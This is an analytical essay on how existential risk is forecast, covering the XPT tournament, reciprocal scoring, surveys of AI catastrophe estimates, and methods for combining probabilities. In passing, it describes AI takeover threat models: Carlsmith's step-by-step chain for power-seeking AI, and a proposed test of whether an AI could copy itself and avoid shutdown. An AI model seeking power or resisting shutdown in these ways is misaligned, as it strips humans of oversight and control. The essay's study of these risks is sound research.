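The best exception is the set of forecasts Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become nuclear powers and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. The proliferation experts' better scores on new nuclear powers came from this set, but on borders, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists did no better than generalists. They also found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

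These results show that some skill can last for 25 years, but the lasting advantage belonged to people who knew the subject, so the results don't favour superforecasters in particular. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving events that were neither too common nor too rare, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years, whereas extinction has no past cases. The researchers list other weaknesses, including small samples and a rushed schedule, and say that few people expected to find any skill that far ahead.

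Long-term questions also require arithmetic that short-term ones don't. Someone who thinks the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year should give 63% for a century, if the years are independent. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. A forecaster who averages could judge next year's risk perfectly and still understate the risk over the century by a factor of 63.

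### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the later stages, the organisers brought the two groups together to debate. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

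For questions up to 2030, the organisers could reward accuracy once the outcomes were known. For later dates, they rewarded the participants who best predicted the other participants' answers. They also offered prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

The table gives the median estimates for 2100 from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from a summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For AI, the organisers counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

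| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI rows compare 88 superforecasters with about 30 AI experts. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 6%. The same participants' medians without the assumption were 0.225% and 2%, so the assumption reduced the ratio between the two medians from about nine to six.

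Hardly any participants changed their minds during four months of debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They suggest it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. These participants also overestimated how much AI risk other people saw.

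Some participants offered more ordinary explanations in the comments on the institute's announcement. The debate took place in written threads, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the subject by then. Another had wanted to set up calls to find out where people disagreed. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

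The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already fear extinction are more likely to study it, and critics of the Lugar survey made the same point about security experts and the threats they study. This self-selection is a fair reason to discount the experts' estimates somewhat, regardless of one's view of superforecasters.

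### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in a blog post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* It highlighted four AI outcomes. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test), and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

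| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster progress in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are closer to a single surprise that favours the experts by a factor of two to four. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios.

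Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect general optimism about technology instead of knowledge about AI.

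Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Superforecasters matched specialists in the specialists' own fields, which gives some support to the view that forecasting skill is general. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Even the groups' medians, which were more accurate than individuals, did not beat the trend rule.

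The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. But they are useless as guides to extinction, since under a rule that nothing will change, the chance of extinction is always 0%.

The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had mostly given low estimates, anyone who thinks forecasting skill carries over to long-run questions would have had a reason to trust those estimates. As it is, the tournament's record gives no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse.

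A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill and risk estimates are unrelated, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose that participants' scores on these questions would have a correlation of only 0.25 with their scores on another 38 of the same kind. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

In a sample of 169 people, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.08 in either direction, so the measured figure could easily be as low as 0.07. The results are evidence against a strong link but are consistent with a modest one.

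More questions of the same kind would measure skill better, but they would still provide little evidence about whether powerful AI would lead to disaster. Superforecasters said that if they became certain that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, they would raise their estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%. So even if they were proved completely wrong about the speed of AI progress, their estimate would remain well below the experts'.

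Anyone who wants to follow the best short-term forecasters must also choose among them, because their estimates of AI risk differ. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus have strong records and that their estimates of AI risk are higher than the average superforecaster's. Hadshar lists a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median.

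### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked against outcomes until then, so researchers have looked for other ways to score them. The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method for questions that nobody can resolve. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two independent teams. Each person forecasts the other team's median answer, and the prize is inversely proportional to the square of the error.

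Suppose the question is the chance of extinction by 2100, the other team's median is 3%, and a forecaster who answers 2% gets $10 for being off by one percentage point. A forecaster who answers 1% is off by two points and gets a quarter as much, $2.50. A forecaster who has good private reasons to believe 10%, and says so, is off by seven points and gets about 20 cents.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues use an example to explain why rewarding matching answers could produce honest work instead of lazy guessing. Three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all their answers match. They could all win by writing down zero without any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and everybody expects careful research to lead to the same answer, say 500 million, then Bob and Charlie can win only by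 doing the research as well.

They also consider a forecaster who has read an obscure article and fears that the other team has missed it. If each of the 50 people on that team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so the forecaster should use it. This reasoning supports using facts that people accept once they see them, but not an argument that most of the other team would read and reject.

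The evidence for reciprocal scoring is good but limited. In a randomised experiment, forecasters who predicted each other's answers were as accurate as forecasters graded on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, skilled forecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths, and Karger, Monrad and colleagues judge that the ranking holds up in hindsight. But the experiment had to use questions with known answers, so applying its result to extinction requires the same extrapolation as applying a superforecaster's record. The assumption that careful research leads everyone to the same answer also looks doubtful for AI risk, since the XPT's participants still disagreed after months of research.

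In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted other people's. The score was based only on how accurately they predicted other people's forecasts. People with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five AI experts.

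If the ability to predict opinions indicates good judgement about the world, these figures support the low estimates. But Hadshar mentions that the superforecasters' scores may mostly reflect how well they know their colleagues. Superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts, and they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

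### Searching for a question that both sides would accept

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out what evidence could settle the disagreement. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work on a problem together. The participants spent eight weeks on background reading, written debate and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

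At the start of the project, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project. The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by then, and the worried group gave 88%.

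Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides, which was roughly 20 percentage points, by about 1 point.

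A gap this wide can't have a crux that both sides expect to close it. By the rules of probability, a sceptic's present estimate must be at least the chance of some piece of evidence multiplied by the estimate the sceptic would hold after seeing it. For evidence that would raise a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%,

chance of the evidence ≤ 0.12% / 20% = 0.6%

So a consistent sceptic must think such evidence is very unlikely to appear. It would be decisive if it did, but neither side can count on that.

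McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measured how informative the answers to various questions would be about extinction from AI. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their forecast of extinction from AI. A score of 100% means that the answer would be as informative as learning whether AI will cause extinction.

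The highest-scoring question, whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3%. The highest-scoring of the popular questions on forecasting websites scored 0.28%, and one about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. There were only eight raters, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that sceptics would learn far more from harm done by AI than from progress in its abilities. The XPT's AI questions that have been resolved so far are about benchmarks and other signs of progress.

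The two sides of the adversarial collaboration disagreed much less when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. They differed mainly about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

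The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. A superforecaster's record gives some support to the sceptics' assumption, because the world usually does change slowly over a year or two. But that record comes from periods when nothing like the arrival of a more capable species happened, so it can't show whether the assumption would hold if something like that did happen.

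### AI systems as forecasters

The same issues now arise for AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes a set of 1,000 such questions, which a program generates and regularly updates. Some concern data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

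In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute had projected parity for November 2026 in an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

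Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objected in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with systems answering different questions today. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters.

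Good Judgment also points out that the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* tested 527 ForecastBench entries against those prices and found that 437 did significantly worse and none demonstrably better. This doesn't refute parity with superforecasters, who may not beat the prices either, but it suggests that some of the systems' apparent skill comes from the people who trade on the markets.

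*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a contest with current human forecasts. A team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every AI system.

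Anyone who trusts superforecasters on extinction because of their short-term accuracy should now give nearly equal weight to the best AI systems' estimates. Many people would hesitate to do so, for reasons that also apply to human forecasters. ForecastBench ranks a system about 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so a high rank shows skill over weeks, not decades. Unlike human forecasters, AI systems can answer thousands of questions at little expense, which would let researchers check whether events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. But none of those events would be an extinction, and a system that relies on market prices would have no useful price to copy, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

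## What the estimates of AI catastrophe measure

Current estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from far below 1% to almost 100%, but few measure the same thing. Some refer to the death of every human and others to a loss of $100 billion, and many don't specify a date by which the catastrophe would occur.

These figures reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported the warning. Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) reports that Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing every human at more than 10% over the next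 ten years.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) lists figures from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other well-known people. The highest is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

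Surveys mostly give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, which ran in May and June 2026 and asked about catastrophes. The institute also runs the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts similar questions to four language models and takes the median of their answers. It launched AIRO in September 2026 with the post *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*.

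In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. The last survey in the table is AI Impacts' 2023 poll of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their answers on extinction.

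| Who | Event | By when | Estimate | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% | Public comment |
| Dario Amodei | "Catastrophic outcome" | Not given | 10% to 25% | Public statements |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | Not given | About 50% | Interview |
| Marcus Williams | Human extinction | Within three years | 70% | Personal estimate, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
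| LEAP experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | Median of a survey |
| AIRO | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | Median of four language models |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from one kind of AI risk | Late 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, 21.5% for the highest | Average of experts, assuming no new safeguards |
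| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not given | Median 5%, average 16.2% | 1,321 researchers |

### Event, date and conditions

The event that an estimate refers to can easily change when others report it, as with Amodei's 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, whereas Scribner calls it the chance of a catastrophic outcome. A catastrophic outcome could include a lasting loss of human control in which most people survive.

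That difference can be large. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of the population or the economy. One reader objected that this covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they saw from AI, because AI could take over without shrinking the population or the economy that far. LEAP's question also leaves out a takeover that kills few people, while AI Impacts' question includes it.

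Estimates also depend on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. In the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimates of the probability that an AI catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity were four to six times as high as those for extinction from AI.

Dates affect some people's answers much more than others'. The table gives the tournament's medians for extinction from AI by three dates.

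| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap between these groups' estimates can therefore be enormous or moderate, depending on which year's estimates are quoted.

Many estimates also depend on an assumption that people leave out when they repeat the number. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. If he thought such measures had a 50% chance of happening and would reduce the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

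LEAP measured how much forecasts depend on the pace of AI progress by asking for estimates under slow and rapid scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. For 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%, about a twelvefold difference.

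Given these differences, Amodei and the LEAP experts may not disagree much. Amodei expects rapid progress, so the experts' comparable figure for 2100 is 10%, not 5%. The event he describes is also broader than theirs, which could explain most of the remaining gap.

Hubinger's disagreement with the experts is larger than the fivefold gap between his 10% and their 2%. Their estimate runs to 2050, while his ends in 2036. If the experts' risk after 2030 is spread evenly, their figure for 2036 is about 0.8%. Hubinger was also estimating the chance that everyone dies, which is less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. If a catastrophe that size is four times as likely as extinction, as it was for the tournament's AI experts, his answer to LEAP's question would be over 40%, about 50 times theirs. Hubinger may believe that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would probably kill everyone,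 in which case the ratio is closer to 12.

### Who answers

The people who answer also differ, and they often choose whether to take part. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 (14%) responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" point of view. If other sceptics did the same, the median of 5% is too high. Researchers who declined because they thought the danger too obvious to need another survey could have lowered it, and nobody knows the views of the other 86%.

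Selection has a clearer effect on estimates from people who attend events about AI risk. Before the talks at a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' question and gave an average of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap between the audience and the surveyed researchers to self-selection, but the organisers had also added a remark about AI developing unimpeded, and the researchers' survey was more than two years old. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100.

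Some newer surveys of researchers did not collect probabilities, so their results are hard to compare with these figures. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threats were not the main answer. This is consistent with the 5% median, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports another survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI, which someone could want whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

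### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can change the answer far more than any of this. The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage, after seeing ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

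| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Some accounts give 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from any cause, but that is the one for AI.

Nothing happened between the two surveys that could justify such a change, so at most one set of answers reflects a stable belief. A person who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because these look like small numbers on a percentage scale. The same person, having just seen examples about lightning and presidents, may give odds of one in millions. The experiment cannot show whether the odds format or the examples had the larger effect, because both changed at once. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give one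 group the rare examples as percentages and another group odds with only common examples, such as dice and shared birthdays.

The experiment tested only the public, so it is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but if changing the wording moved AI experts by even a tenth as many orders of magnitude as it moved the public, their median would fall from 3% to about 0.8%.

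Experts can also anchor on numbers in the background material. One tournament participant put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%. He or she suspected that many others had treated published estimates of around 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and had not wanted to exceed them.

The tournament's superforecasters disagreed enormously about the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The highest of their 88 answers was 100 billion times the lowest, not counting answers of exactly zero.

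Most of the spread is among the sceptics. Half of the answers were at or above the median of 0.38%, and since no probability can exceed 100%, those answers span less than two and a half orders of magnitude. The other eight or nine orders lie below the median. Two people who answer 1 in a million and 1 in 10 billion may both mean that extinction from AI is practically impossible, and few people have any experience that would help them choose between the two numbers. The differences between 0.4%, 4% and 40% are more likely to reflect real disagreement about AI.

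Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' estimates for 2100 ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Their estimates for 2030 were further apart, spanning about ten orders of magnitude.

### Two surveys of harm by about 2030

Even when no outcome can test an estimate, readers can check whether it is consistent with other estimates. The Delphi study and LEAP both asked about serious harm from AI over roughly the next five years.

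LEAP asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public said 35%. Forecasters then gave dates on the assumption that such an event would happen. Both the experts and the superforecasters put a one in four chance on its happening by 2031 and an even chance on 2035. The experts' overall probability for 2031 is therefore roughly

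0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

This event should be much more likely than a catastrophe in the Delphi study. Any AI-driven event that kills a million people also meets the threshold of 50 deaths, and both studies have a financial threshold of $100 billion. Yet the Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from "dangerous capabilities" alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. By that estimate, the chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the 24 risks must be at least 21.5%.

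It could be far higher. If the 18 risks rated at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe among them would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated, and they did not ask for the combined probability. But the minimum of 21.5% does not depend on the correlation, and it is higher than LEAP's figure for a milder event.

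Several differences could reconcile the two results:

- The Delphi study also counted intangible catastrophes, such as global democratic collapse, which LEAP's question leaves out.
- It allowed harm from a kind of risk to build up over five years, whereas LEAP asked about an event.
- The 21.5% assumes that governments and companies add no AI-specific safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, the figure was 12%.
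- Saeri and colleagues reported averages and LEAP reported medians. In AI Impacts' survey, the average was more than three times the median.

The two sets of answers therefore do not strictly contradict each other, but the Delphi figures still look high as forecasts of death and destruction. The answer scale may be part of the reason. Experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone who had no idea and divided it equally would give each level 20%. The experts did not simply divide it equally, because their average severity for the worst risks was about 3.5, and an equal division would produce 3.0. But a scale on which catastrophe is one of five options may encourage higher answers than a direct question about a million deaths.

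The financial and death thresholds within each definition also differ in severity. AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, so $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths. By that standard, the Delphi study's financial threshold of $100 billion is about 22 times lower than its threshold of a million deaths, while LEAP's, also $100 billion, is about 900 times higher than its threshold of 50 deaths. A headline that mentions only the million deaths therefore describes the least likely way of meeting the Delphi definition.

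The LEAP experts' probabilities fall unusually slowly as the death toll rises. They gave 62% to an event that kills at least 50 people by 2050, or does equivalent financial damage, and 2% to one that kills more than a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people. The second probability is only about 30 times smaller, although the death toll is 16 million times larger. On Marani and colleagues' curve for epidemics, an increase that large in the death toll would reduce the frequency by a factor of around 100,000. The experts may believe that a global AI catastrophe would have different causes from ordinary AI accidents, so the frequency of small accidents would be little help in estimating its probability. They may also have paid too little attention to the size of the disaster, as some nuclear forecasters seem to have done.

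### Adding parts and multiplying steps

Splitting a catastrophe into possible causes often raises its estimated probability. In a 1978 experiment on fault trees, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. When the list left out several causes, people should have moved all the probability of those causes to "other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. People give more weight to a cause when they see it named, so a long list of dangers tends to produce a higher total than one question about danger in general.

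In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, but the median for that outcome happening because humans fail to control AI was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Grace (2022) noted that different people answered the two questions and that many answers were close to the boundary between 5% and 10%, so the difference may be due to chance.

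The Delphi study listed 24 risks, some of which overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". This is another reason not to add the figures together.

Splitting a catastrophe into successive steps usually has the opposite effect, because the steps' probabilities are multiplied together and every additional step lowers the product. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He considered one kind of disaster, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently take control from humanity by 2070. He gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

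| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
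| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Moderate changes to the probabilities of individual steps can double the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the result to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step like the third deserves 30%, 40% or 50%. Listing the steps doesn't produce agreement either. The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed the report, put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%, 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's original figure.

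Splitting a forecast into steps makes people say which claims they doubt. It also counteracts the appeal of a detailed story, since added detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes it less likely. But few people give a claim 99% when they consider it separately. Six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, and six at 70% to 12%, so an author can lower the answer by splitting the same story into more steps. Forecasters also tend to forget that each step makes the next more likely, which was probably Nate Silver's mistake about Donald Trump's six stages. And a single chain covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out people who deliberately use AI to kill.

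The same arithmetic can produce a high estimate. Suppose humanity will survive advanced AI only if six things go right, such as developers finding reliable safety methods and every major company using them. If each has a 90% chance of going right, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of survival is 53% and the chance of disaster is 47%. A forecaster who has multiplied the steps to disaster can check the result by multiplying the steps to safety. If the two answers do not add to 100%, at least one of the probabilities is wrong or something is missing from one of the chains.

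## How to combine estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Surveys of experts usually combine the individual answers into one headline figure, a step called aggregation. The choice of aggregation rule matters little when the experts roughly agree, but it can determine the result when their answers differ by orders of magnitude.

Suppose five well-informed people estimate the chance of the same AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their combined estimate could be 12%, 1% or 1 in 94,000, depending on the rule used to combine them.

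### Five answers, five results

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average:

(0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 10% + 50%) / 5 ≈ 12.2%

The median is the middle answer, 1%. To get the geometric mean, multiply the five probabilities and take the fifth root:

(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0087, or 0.87%

This figure needs a correction. The same calculation for the chance of no catastrophe gives 85.05%, and the two results add up to only 85.9%. Dividing both by that total raises the chance of a catastrophe to 1.0%. As *Aggregating forecasts* notes, the geometric mean of the odds gives the corrected result directly:

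(1/9,999 × 1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9 × 1/1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0102

Odds of 0.0102 to 1 are a probability of 0.0102 / 1.0102, or 1.0%.

Some forecasters then extremize the result, which means moving it further from 50%. They take the natural logarithm of the odds, multiply it by a chosen factor and convert back. With a factor of 2.5:

ln(0.0102) ≈ −4.58
−4.58 × 2.5 ≈ −11.45
e^(−11.45) ≈ 0.00001, or about 0.001%

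The arithmetic mean is more than 11,000 times the extremized figure, although both come from the same five answers. The effect of one person changing their answer also depends on the rule.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls to 1 in a billion | Highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 12.2% | 20.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
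| The same, extremized by 2.5 | 0.001% | 0.000003% | 0.003% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimates. The person who said 50% contributes 10 of its 12.2 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is far more sensitive to the lowest estimates.

### When each rule makes sense

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. It suits a reader who thinks one of several rival models is right but does not know which. If each of the five people has a one in five chance of being right, the overall chance of a catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and cannot tell which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

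A linear pool with fixed weights can give different results depending on whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose all five people see a warning sign that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If they pool first and then update, their estimate rises from 12.2% to 58%. If each person updates first and they then average the results, they get 31%.

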